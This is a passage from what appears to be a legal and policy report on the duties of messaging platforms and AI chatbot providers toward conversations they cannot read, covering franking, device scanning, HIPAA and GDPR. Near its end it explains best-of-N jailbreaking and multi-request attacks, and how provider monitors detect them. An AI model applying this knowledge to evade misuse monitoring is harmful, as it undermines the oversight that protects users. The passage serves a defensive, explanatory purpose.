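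Reports that no employee has checked can be harder for police to use. At a trial in New Mexico, the commander of the state's child-exploitation unit testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75 per cent of them also required a warrant before police could read them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them first. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court accepted this evidence in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Police could face the same obstacle with an automatic alert from a chatbot whose conversations no employee may read, and getting a warrant might take too long to help someone in immediate danger.

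The American reporting duty may not cover chatbots. JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography* (2026) explains that the duty falls on electronic communication and remote computing services. The Stored Communications Act uses the same categories, and the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. A chatbot company could use that reasoning to argue that it has no duty to report, although OpenAI treats itself as bound by the duty.

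An EU rule comes much closer to the insurer's case. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. If a host becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place", whereas the American section lets providers choose whether to report future crimes.

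These words fit a member's plan to kill a former partner well, but they generally don't cover a plan to die by suicide, because suicide is not usually a crime in Europe. Article 18 therefore repeats the division between danger to others and danger to oneself that American courts drew for therapists. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, ask companies to mark urgent notices as "threat cases", meaning cases where someone's life or safety is at risk and harm is reasonably probable in the foreseeable future.

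Like the American duty, Article 18 applies only once the company becomes aware of something, and another article of the Act forbids governments to impose a general obligation to monitor. Article 18's scope is also unclear in some cases. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) describes a seven-week consultation that asked, among other things, which offences fall within the article under national law. The article may also not cover a chatbot that deletes everything after each answer, since a company that stores nothing for the user may not be a hosting service.

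Being unable to see a conversation does not remove either duty if the knowledge comes from another source. If the former partner sent the insurer a screenshot of the threat, the insurer would know about it, even if encryption had kept it from seeing the conversation.

### Reports from recipients

Messaging companies get much of their knowledge of encrypted conversations from user reports. When someone reports a contact on WhatsApp, the app sends the company the last few messages from that contact in readable form. This does not break the encryption, because the recipient was always free to show the messages to anyone.

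The company then needs to know that the report is genuine, since an angry former partner could invent a threat and attribute it to someone else. Facebook introduced message franking in 2016 to solve this problem for encrypted chats in Messenger. It relies on keyed fingerprints, which are short codes that anyone with the right key can compute from a text. Changing a single letter of the text changes the code completely.

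1. The sender's phone picks a random key *k* and computes a fingerprint *t* of the message. It puts the message and *k* inside the encryption and sends *t* alongside.
2. Facebook cannot read the message, and *t* tells it nothing useful without *k*. It computes a second fingerprint, *s*, from *t*, the names of the sender and recipient, and the time, using a key that only Facebook has. It passes everything on.
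3. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and checks that *t* matches it. If not, the phone refuses to show the message, so a sender cannot avoid being reported by attaching a false fingerprint.
4. If the recipient reports the message, the phone sends Facebook the text together with *k*, *t* and *s*. Facebook recomputes both fingerprints. If they match, the named sender's account sent exactly those words at that time.

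The proof convinces only Facebook, because nobody else has the key used to make *s*. Messages therefore keep some deniability, the property that a recipient cannot prove to others who wrote a message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) lists deniability among the protections that people expect from encrypted messaging. In 2018 the cryptographer Yevgeniy Dodis and three colleagues found a flaw in the technique that let a sender deliver an abusive attachment that the recipient saw but that was missing from the report to Facebook, and Facebook fixed the flaw.

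Franking lets a company act on a message it could not read when delivering it, while everyone else's messages stay private. It works only if the recipient is willing to complain, so it doesn't help when two people plan a crime together, because neither will report the other.

Courts have started to attach duties to user reports. In August 2026, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to provide a clearly visible way to report child sexual exploitation and to have a human review each report within 48 hours. That deadline is demanding for a company of Meta's size, but it would be far too long for the insurer's member.

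### What metadata can reveal

End-to-end encryption hides what people write, but not who writes to whom or when. A company can notice an adult account that contacts dozens of unrelated teenagers, and can look at unencrypted profile pictures and group names. WhatsApp says it uses this kind of information, along with user reports, to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child abuse material.

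In 2021 India introduced a requirement that messaging services be able to trace who first shared a given message. Knodel and colleagues note that this does not technically violate the confidentiality guarantee of end-to-end encryption, because the first sender's identity is not part of the message, though many users would be surprised to hear this.

Metadata is a poor guide to the dangers in the insurer's case. A predator's contacts form a pattern across many accounts, but a member who talks to a chatbot at 2 a.m. may be suicidal or may have insomnia and a billing question. Meta's Incognito Chat leaves even less metadata to examine, because its relay is designed to hide which user sent a request.

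Knodel and colleagues explain that end-to-end encryption (E2EE) also requires that an outsider be unable to learn anything about a message's content, including whether it contains a particular word. A safety signal, a short automated notice that a chat contains a suicide risk, would reveal something about the content even if it quoted none of the text. A company that sent such signals without the user's agreement could not honestly describe its service as E2EE in the strict sense, though the service might still offer more privacy than an ordinary chatbot.

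### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

If the carrier cannot read a message in transit, the phone can examine it before encryption. Apple announced the best-known system of this kind in August 2021. It would have checked photographs being uploaded to iCloud for known child sexual abuse images.

A program called NeuralHash turned each photograph into a short number that was meant to stay the same if somebody resized or recompressed the picture. The phone compared this number with a list made from known abuse images, and an image could enter the list only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it. Apple scrambled the list with a secret key, so the phone's owner could not read it and the phone could not determine whether a photograph matched.

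The phone then attached an encrypted "safety voucher" to each upload, containing the result and a small copy of the picture. Each voucher for a matching picture gave Apple one piece of a decryption key, and Apple set the system to require about 30 pieces before it could open any of them. An employee would then look at the small copies of the matching pictures, and if they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

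The main objection was that the system could search for any images put on its list. The computer scientists Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve colleagues argued in October 2021 that a government could demand that political images be added, and that users would have no good way to detect the change. They also objected to searching on the phone itself, because a phone that inspects its owner's private files for someone else is different from a company inspecting its own servers. Apple answered that it would refuse such demands, that every country would get the same list, and that the rule about two organisations would stop any one government from adding to it. This answer relied on Apple being able to refuse, and critics pointed out that Apple obeys local law wherever it sells phones.

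The other dispute was about accuracy. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made harmless pictures that produced the same number as unrelated ones. Apple replied that a second, secret check on its servers, the threshold, and the human reviewer would catch such false matches.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after privacy advocates protested. In July 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote that they had found no reason why scanning on devices could not be safe in many situations, but Apple cancelled the plan that December. In August 2023 it told a child-safety group that scanning everyone's private photographs would give data thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance, which is close to what its critics had said two years before.

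Even if Apple was right the first time, its design would be hard to adapt to the insurer's chatbot. Apple's system searched for copies of pictures that experts had already identified, while a threat to kill a former partner is new text whose meaning a classifier can only estimate. Apple could wait for about 30 matches before acting, but a person may announce a suicide only once. The last step in Apple's system was for an employee to review the evidence, which is impossible when no employee can read the conversation.

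Apple kept a more limited feature from the same announcement. It detects nude pictures in a child's messages on the phone, blurs them, warns the child and offers help, all without informing Apple. The New Mexico court ordered similar protection for Meta's teenage users in the state. Meta must keep blurring suspected nude images, and its warnings about possible sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, must strongly encourage the teenager to end the conversation. Nobody outside the conversation has to read the messages, because the person warned is the person at risk. This kind of protection would therefore suit the suicidal member, but it would not help the former partner.

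### Compulsory scanning in the EU and the UK

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to detect child sexual abuse. The orders could cover known images, new images and grooming. The grooming provision is the most relevant to chatbots, because a service can detect grooming only by interpreting conversations.

The proposal lost its compulsory part as it went through the EU's two lawmaking bodies. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude E2EE services from detection orders. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position without compulsory detection, and the two bodies then had to negotiate a common text. The Council would instead let services keep scanning voluntarily, by making their temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, last extended to 3 April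 2026, permanent. Privacy campaigners still objected to the Council's version because it would require services to reduce the risks they identify, and a regulator might treat encryption as one.

Britain kept the power to compel companies to scan messages. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, issue a notice requiring a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom can also require a company to use its best efforts to develop such technology. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain an independent expert's report and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate.

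Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology had met minimum standards of accuracy. The government kept the power in the bill, so both sides could claim to have won. Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024, and it cannot require a company to use a technology until standards exist for accrediting it.

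For private messages, Ofcom's power covers only child sexual abuse, and the Commission's proposal has the same limit. Neither would require anyone to look for the insurer's member in either version of the case.

### Suits that treat encryption as a bad design

American law has no equivalent of section 121, so state attorneys general and victims have gone to court. To get around Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, they argue that the fault lies in the company's own design. Courts have reached different results so far, and none has held that encryption alone makes a product defective.

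New Mexico's suit against Meta has gone furthest. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, and imposed $375 million in penalties. Security experts were alarmed that the state had used Meta's 2023 decision to encrypt Messenger as evidence against the company. Schneier (2026), in *New Mexico’s Meta Ruling and Encryption*, quoted an essay warning that company lawyers were learning that "ignorance is safer than inquiry".

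The second phase of the case went better for encryption. On 6 August 2026 the judge found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance that harmred young people's mental health and exposed them to sexual exploitation. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the state's claim concerned the platforms' design. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million but refused the state's request to prohibit E2EE. For Facebook, he weighed the small number of teenage users in New Mexico against the benefits encryption may offer people elsewhere. He found that WhatsApp was not a cause of the nuisance and that its privacy benefits outweighed any risk its encryption posed to teenagers.

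The judge based his reasoning on what Meta actively did. Facebook and Instagram recommended teenagers' accounts to adults and adults' accounts to teenagers, which he considered the most significant source of harm, while WhatsApp does not recommend accounts. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

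Apple won a federal case with facts similar to those in West Virginia's. On 14 July 2026 a judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by abuse victims who said Apple had let predators store images of them on iCloud. NBC Palm Springs (2026) calls the ruling a significant victory for Section 230. The judge said lawmakers should be responsible for protecting children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* adds that the judge thought the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple to act as well.

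West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 for expanding E2EE and abandoning tools that could have identified illegal images, as the Washington Examiner's *Apple iCloud accused of failing to stop ‘child porn’* (2026) reports. Apple tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that it was acting under a federal officer when it reported to NCMEC, but the federal court disagreed and sent the case back. The suit continues, and no court has yet ruled on whether the design was unlawful. The outcome may settle little about E2EE, because Apple could have searched most iCloud photos without breaking encryption.

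Nevada has taken a narrower approach to Meta's encryption of Messenger. In July 2026 a state court found it reasonably likely that Meta had broken consumer law by failing to disclose what it knew about the risks this encryption posed to children. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026) describes the preliminary injunction, which forbids false statements and omissions about the encryption's safety to Nevadans under 18. Meta may continue encrypting messages. By the same logic, an insurer might be free to offer a chatbot whose conversations no human can read, but not to advertise its privacy while hiding that nobody would see an emergency.

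### Instagram gives up encryption

On 8 May 2026, five days before it launched Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional E2EE for direct messages on Instagram. Meta said very few people had used the option. Critics replied that Meta had buried it several taps deep in the settings and never turned it on by default, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026). *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* notes that some outside analysts suspected the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety groups.

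Meta voluntarily made Instagram messages readable, but in New Mexico keeping them readable is now a legal duty. The August judgment requires messages there to stay without E2EE for five years, unless the state agrees otherwise or the court changes the order.

Christakis and Swire see a two-track strategy in these moves, with strong privacy on WhatsApp, where people mostly talk to existing contacts, and more moderation on Instagram, where strangers find each other. The New Mexico judge made much the same distinction. A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it doesn't introduce users to predators but also isn't a private channel between two people who know each other.

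### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Christakis and Swire also present the argument that private chatbots raise the old dispute again. In both settings a company chooses to encrypt, users choose the encrypted service, and services whose providers can read conversations remain on the market. A government that wants access has to show that the benefit to investigations justifies the loss of privacy and security for everyone else. They doubt that a government can usually show this, because police now have location records, device data, cloud backups and much other evidence.

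This argument is good for investigations, which mostly take place after a crime, but weaker for rescues. Location records may help detectives establish where the member went, but no one would have learned from them at 2 a.m. that a former partner was in danger.

The comparison also fails because a chatbot company's own model writes half of the conversation, which weakens the defences that messaging companies rely on. Section 230 covers information that comes from someone else, and a model's answer is hard to classify that way, although courts have yet to settle the point. A duty could resemble part of the New Mexico judgment, in which the judge declined to ban E2EE but ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexual exchanges with its chatbots. Meta can work towards that by training the model and running classifiers beside it, and neither requires an employee to read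 a chat. (The judge exempted WhatsApp, so the order does not appear to cover Incognito Chat there.) A court could in principle also require a company to make its model respond well to a suicidal user, since that would not require an employee to read the chat either.

Franking depends on a recipient who reports the message, and such a duty would not replace that recipient. In the insurer's case, only the member could report the chat. A suicidal member might agree to share it with a nurse, but a member who plans to kill a former partner has every reason to refuse, and the former partner does not know there is anything to report.

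## What does health-data law ask of a company that holds records it cannot read?

A messaging company has few duties concerning messages it cannot read, but a company that stores patients' records takes on duties under US health-privacy law simply by holding them, even if it has only encrypted copies and no key. These duties protect the records from theft, loss and misuse, but do not require the company to help a patient in danger.

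### Covered entities and business associates

The main American law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces its privacy and security rules. The rules apply first to *covered entities*, which are health plans, health-care providers who bill electronically, and clearinghouses that convert claims between formats. The insurer in the running example is a health plan, so HIPAA covers it.

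A *business associate* is an outside company that handles patient data on a covered entity's behalf, such as a billing firm. The insurer's model provider is one, because it receives members' messages and produces answers for the insurer. If the model provider rents machines from a cloud company, that company is also a business associate.

HIPAA requires a written contract at each link in this chain that sets out what the business associate may do with the data and what it must do. HHS's *Business Associates* explains that the business associate may use the data to help the covered entity with its health-care work, but not for its own purposes, except to run its business properly. A subcontractor must accept the same restrictions, so the host cannot have wider permissions than the model provider. HHS enforces the requirement. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University settled with the department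 after storing data about more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without such a contract.

### A host without the key

Some cloud companies store only encrypted patient data and never receive the key. HHS's *Cloud Computing* guidance, last reviewed in December 2022, calls this a "no-view" service and still treats the company as a business associate. The legal definition depends on whether a company receives or maintains the data, and a company can do both without being able to read it.

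HHS also gives the practical reason that encryption stops outsiders from reading a record but does not stop malware from corrupting it or ensure that doctors can open it after a disaster. The host therefore has to analyse the risks, control who can use its administrative tools and plan for emergencies. It can divide some of this work with its customer, as long as they record the arrangement in writing. For example, a hospital may check the identity of everyone who logs in while the host manages the encryption.

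If someone steals the data, the host must notify its customer, unless the encryption met HHS's standard and the thief did not get the key. The host must also report attempted break-ins it learns of. HIPAA does not similarly require the host to tell the customer that a patient is in danger.

Companies that only carry data are exempt from these duties. HHS treats the postal service and its electronic equivalents as *conduits*, even if they store the data briefly in transit. The relay that Fastly runs for Meta's private chatbot works much like a conduit. A model provider with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract probably does not count as one, even though it keeps nothing, because it processes the messages and generates replies. A company that runs a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is probably not a conduit either, since software on its machines decrypts and processes the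 messages. HHS's guidance discusses neither arrangement, so both conclusions are inferences from its definitions.

HIPAA also exempts a company that receives only de-identified data, meaning data from which the customer has removed identifying details by an approved method. Removing those details from a live conversation is hard, because the member may type a name, address or employer at any moment.

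Under HIPAA, it matters whether a cloud company knew it was holding medical records, but once it knows, its duties are the same whether or not it knows what they reveal about a patient. When a customer stores patient data without telling the company, the company has a defence if it corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, that it had such data. HHS can extend that period, but the defence fails if the company's ignorance came from wilful neglect.

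In 2019 HHS listed ten failures for which a business associate is directly liable to the government. Mondaq's *OCR Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates Under HIPAA* and Rebecca Gwilt's *New HHS Fact Sheet on Direct Liability of Business Associates under HIPAA* set out the list, which includes poor security, retaliation against people who complain, and disclosure of more data than necessary, but not failure to protect a patient from harm.

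In its guidance, HHS assumes that the customer can open its own records, and it forbids the host to block the customer's access. The guidance therefore does not show that HHS has approved of records nobody can read. A hospital that rents encrypted storage still has nurses who look at the chart, so little is lost if the host cannot. The insurer has promised never to look at its members' chats, so nobody reads them the way nurses read a chart.

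### When HIPAA permits a warning

HIPAA's main provision on dangerous patients is section 164.512(j) of title 45 of the federal regulations. Under the current eCFR text, a covered entity "may" disclose patient data without the patient's permission if it believes in good faith that it has to do so to avert or reduce a "serious and imminent threat" to anyone's health or safety. The recipient must be someone who can reasonably be expected to act on the threat, such as the police or the intended victim.

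HHS's *Does HIPAA permit a doctor to contact a patient's family* confirms that a provider may also alert relatives or the police when patients are a danger to themselves. HIPAA therefore treats the member's suicide plan the same way as the plan to kill a former partner, but the California courts distinguished between them in *Tarasoff* and *Bellah*.

Both doctors and insurers can use this permission. Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's reprint of the rule and of HHS's replies to public comments, states that health plans may make these disclosures. Some commenters wanted to leave the decision to the treating physician, or to require three physicians to confirm it. HHS refused to narrow the provision this way, though it agreed that the circumstances would be rare.

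A mistaken belief can still be in good faith. HHS presumes good faith if the belief is based on the covered entity's "actual knowledge" or on a credible account from a person who appears to have knowledge or authority. That person need not be a doctor or a police officer. If the former partner phoned the insurer and sent a screenshot of the threat, the insurer could rely on that.

An alert from a classifier fits the presumption less well, because the classifier is not a person and its score is hard to call "actual knowledge" when nobody has read the message behind it. The insurer could still act on the alert if it honestly believed there was a serious and imminent threat, but it might have to defend that belief without the presumption. HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* says the department will not second-guess a health professional's good-faith judgment of how dangerous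 a patient is. An insurer that acts on an alert before any clinician has looked at the case cannot easily claim that protection.

A separate, narrower part of 164.512(j) deals with confessions. A covered entity may tell the police that someone has admitted taking part in a violent crime, but not if it learned this in counselling or therapy. Suppose the insurer offered its chatbot as counselling and the member confessed to the killing the next day. The insurer might be unable to use this part of the rule to report the confession, although HIPAA would have allowed a warning the night before.

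All of these disclosures are optional. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), HIPAA requires a covered entity to disclose data only when patients ask for their own or when HHS needs it for an investigation. When HHS issued the rule, it explained in the Federal Register (2000) that 164.512(j) was "not intended to create a duty to warn or disclose". An insurer that read the plan to kill the former partner and did nothing would not have violated HIPAA.

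However, the insurer cannot give up this permission by promising not to use it. Covered entities must give patients a notice of their privacy practices, and they may use it to announce stricter limits than HIPAA's. But section 164.520 forbids them to limit their right to disclose data to avert a serious and imminent threat. The insurer can still promise never to read the chats. It then keeps its right to warn the former partner but may never learn of a reason to do so.

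### What the model provider may do by itself

Section 164.512(j) permits covered entities to make emergency disclosures but does not mention business associates. A business associate may disclose patient data only as its contract allows or the law requires. The insurer can extend its emergency permission to the model provider through the contract, which may authorise most things the insurer could lawfully do itself. Without such a term, a model provider that phones the police about the member's threat probably breaches both the contract and HIPAA, even if it acts in good faith.

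During the COVID-19 pandemic, public health agencies asked business associates for patient data to help them respond. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Under HIPAA To Allow Uses and Disclosures* (2020) records that some of these companies could not help in time because their contracts did not expressly allow it. HHS therefore announced that it would not penalise companies that shared the data in good faith and told the covered entity within ten days. Nixon Peabody's *OCR will not penalize health care vendors for certain COVID-19 related disclosures* (2020) explains that a covered entity can normally delegate such disclosures, but only if the contract expressly describes the delegation. The waiver concerned public health reporting, which has its own part of the rule, and did not extend to warnings about dangerous patients, but the same restriction on business associates applies to both.

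A contract may also let a business associate disclose data for its own management or legal responsibilities. Unless the law requires the disclosure, the recipient must first give reasonable assurances that they will keep the information confidential, and must report any leak. This makes the provision a poor basis for a warning, because it would be absurd to ask a former partner for such assurances before telling them that someone intends to kill them.

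Another exception protects whistleblowers. A business associate that believes the insurer's service is endangering patients may take the matter to a health regulator or to its own lawyer. The exception might help an engineer who thinks the chatbot handles suicidal members badly, but it does not cover calling a victim.

The model provider could more simply tell the insurer it works for, and an ordinary HIPAA contract can easily provide for such a report. A state could go further and require model providers to warn the police or the victim, and HIPAA would then permit the warning as a disclosure required by law.

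### State law and the clinician's duty

HIPAA imposes no duty to warn or protect. In the United States, such duties come mostly from state law, and HHS advises providers to consult the state laws that apply to their profession. As in *Tarasoff*, these duties generally fall on the clinician treating the dangerous person, and a company does not acquire them by storing the clinician's files.

The people with a duty to warn are therefore often not the ones HIPAA regulates. HIPAA may not cover a therapist who takes only cash and never bills electronically, but in California that therapist must still protect a victim whom a patient has seriously threatened. The insurer has many duties under HIPAA but may have no duty to the former partner. If it employed a licensed therapist to supervise the chatbot, a court might find that the therapist did have such a duty. It is less clear what duty the therapist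 would have to anyone if the insurer's privacy promise prevented them from opening the chats.

State law can also forbid disclosures that HIPAA permits. In *Thapar v. Zezulka*, the Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt a duty to warn, partly because a state confidentiality statute let mental-health professionals report a threat to the police or medical staff but not to the intended victim. HHS said in 2000 that 164.512(j) does not override such laws. Under such a statute, a therapist who learned of the member's plan could call the police but not the former partner.

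### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides the roles in a similar way. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. The insurer would be the controller, and the model provider would usually be its processor. A processor must keep the data secure and tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. If a processor decides for itself what the data is for, it counts as a controller for that activity under Article 28. A model provider that phoned the police on its own initiative would therefore need its own legal ground.

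EU law is less categorical than HHS about data the holder cannot interpret. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. A host that held only encrypted chats might try a similar argument. But the case was about coded comments that a public body had passed to a consultancy, not encrypted storage.

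Article 6 of the GDPR lists the grounds on which a company may use personal data. One of them is protecting the "vital interests" of any person, which broadly means saving a life. Health data also needs a ground under Article 9, where the vital-interests ground applies only if the person whose data it is cannot physically or legally give consent. The standard example is an unconscious patient whose medical history a hospital needs.

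A member typing at 2 a.m. is conscious, and being suicidal does not automatically make an adult legally incapable of consenting. Britain's data-protection regulator, which applies a nearly identical law, says an organisation cannot rely on vital interests to process health data if the person can consent but refuses.

The condition applies even when someone else's life is at risk. Suppose the insurer could not warn the former partner without disclosing something about the member's mental health. Under a literal reading of Article 9, the insurer could not rely on vital interests, because the member is able to consent and has not. This is a strange result, since a person planning a killing is very unlikely to agree to a warning.

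The insurer might have other legal grounds for disclosure. A bare warning that the member has threatened to kill someone may contain no health data, although the GDPR separately restricts the use of data about criminal offences. National laws can also permit disclosures in the public interest. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, for instance, has a provision for protecting children and vulnerable adults that can apply when asking for consent would undermine that protection. A European insurer would have to work out its legal ground for each kind of emergency in advance, while an American one can start from 164.512(j) for both kinds.

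### Why most consumer chatbots fall outside HIPAA

HIPAA does not protect most people who tell a chatbot about their health. HHS explains that the Privacy Rule applies only to covered entities, which pass its restrictions on to their business associates by contract. When somebody uses ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is not a health plan or a health-care provider, and it isn't handling the messages on behalf of one. If the member wrote the same words about dying to ChatGPT instead of the insurer's chatbot, those words would be ordinary customer data.

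HIPAA therefore neither restricts OpenAI's referrals to the police nor gives the company a standard for making them. Other laws apply, including the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which a company may violate if it breaks its own privacy promises. HIPAA generally applies to a wellness app if a clinic offers it to patients as part of their care, but generally does not if people download the same app for themselves.

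### Anthropic's HIPAA terms

A covered entity that wants to use a leading model needs a HIPAA contract with the model's supplier, and the terms affect how much of a conversation is kept. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* sets out the choices for organisations that use its Claude models. Anthropic uses "Covered Models" to mean models, such as Claude Fable 5, that it offers only with 30 days of data retention. The term is unrelated to HIPAA's "covered entities".

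An insurer that builds its own chatbot would normally connect to Claude through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets the insurer's software send requests to Anthropic's. The insurer has three main options.

| Type of API account | Data retention | Does Anthropic's HIPAA contract apply? | Can it use the Covered Models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready | Standard | Yes | Yes |
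| Regular | Zero | Yes | No |
| Regular | Standard | No | Yes |

Anthropic tells customers not to send patient data through the third type of account, so the insurer must choose between zero retention and the Covered Models. With zero retention, any request to a Covered Model returns an error unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. With a HIPAA-ready account, the insurer can use Claude Fable 5, but its members' messages to that model will stay on Anthropic's systems for 30 days. HIPAA allows both choices. It restricts what a business associate does with patient data but does not require the company to delete each message as soon as the model has answered.

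Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy, according to a separate help article. It may also store text when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse or harm. After the member's message at 2 a.m., Anthropic might therefore have a record that a classifier had flagged something, without the words that triggered it. It could link that record to the insurer's account, but to the member only if the insurer's software had sent something that identified them.

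An insurer that buys Claude through another company's cloud has to check whose contract applies. According to Anthropic's page on Covered Models, its HIPAA contract does not cover services bought through a third-party cloud provider. But Anthropic elsewhere lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service, among the products the contract covers. Which contract applies could matter in an emergency, because a business associate may disclose patient data only as its own contract allows.

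### What the insurer could do at 2 a.m.

Suppose the insurer has a regular account with zero retention and, as it promised, records nothing in its own app. The model provider's classifier flags the member's message. HIPAA does not require the provider to act on the flag. The provider may pass it to the insurer if their contract allows that, but it may not call the police, an ambulance or the former partner unless the contract allows the call or a law requires it.

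If the alert reaches the insurer and identifies a suicidal member, the insurer can share the member's data more easily than under 164.512(j). HIPAA lets covered entities share patient data with a health-care provider for treatment, even if the threat is not imminent. These disclosures are also exempt from the usual rule that limits them to the minimum necessary, so the insurer could give an ambulance crew the member's address, medication and psychiatric history.

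The insurer could not use this route to warn the former partner, who is not treating anyone. It would have to rely on 164.512(j) and disclose only what the former partner needed to know, which would include the member's name and the threat but probably not a diagnosis.

The insurer could prepare for both emergencies before it launched the chatbot. Its contract could require the model provider to send each serious alert to an office at the insurer that is staffed at night, with a code that only the insurer could match to a member. The insurer could authorise the provider to call emergency services if nobody answered, provided it had given the provider a way to learn the member's name and address. It could also adopt Lior's idea of an emergency contact and have members authorise the call when they sign up. HIPAA permits all of these steps but does not require any of them.

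## How do AI supply contracts divide watching from responding?

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed the terms for their strongest models during 2026 to solve the same problem. Many business customers did not want anyone at the AI company to read their text, but the AI companies wanted to catch hackers who spread an attack over many requests. Both companies divided the work in a similar way: the model provider's software monitors the traffic, and the deployer's staff investigate what it finds. This suits a bank with a security team much better than the health insurer in the running example, because the software is looking for hackers and the insurer has promised its members that nobody will read their chats.

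### Why Anthropic began to keep conversations

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days whenever a business used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements and applied whether the customer bought the model from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their chats.

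Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A program that checks each version separately and then deletes it cannot detect that the same person sent them all. Anthropic also gives government espionage and campaigns to steal data for ransom as examples.

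OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters a simpler example, according to The Next Web. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either question could come from a student or a security engineer, but together they may show that somebody is preparing a cyberattack. To connect them, the software needs some record of the first conversation when the second one arrives.

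Stolen passwords and access keys cause a similar difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a thief using a company's key sends requests that look ordinary individually, so the theft shows up only as a change in the pattern of traffic.

Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. If its software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

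Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that the decision posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept its private test questions. Banks and hospitals that let another company hold their data also had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

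### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find the same patterns without showing its staff any text. OpenAI described it roughly as follows.

1. The customer's software sends a request to the model, and OpenAI's existing automated checks assess that single exchange.
2. The text then goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
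3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records, and may show OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

In the fourth step, OpenAI receives a safety signal. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, contrasted this with Anthropic's June rule in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He added that zero retention had moved the work of investigating to the customer.

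OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It appears to have acted on both promises, because its current data terms, updated after 24 September, list ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option and refer readers to Appendix A of the white paper. Customers who choose the option must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The Next Web reports that the early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks, and that Abridge, which makes software for writing up medical visits, helped shape the design.

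OpenAI also kept ZDR available for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI offers ZDR only to API customers it has approved.

The current terms give OpenAI more room to keep text than the August preview suggested. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it gives written notice in advance. It may then use either of two other arrangements:

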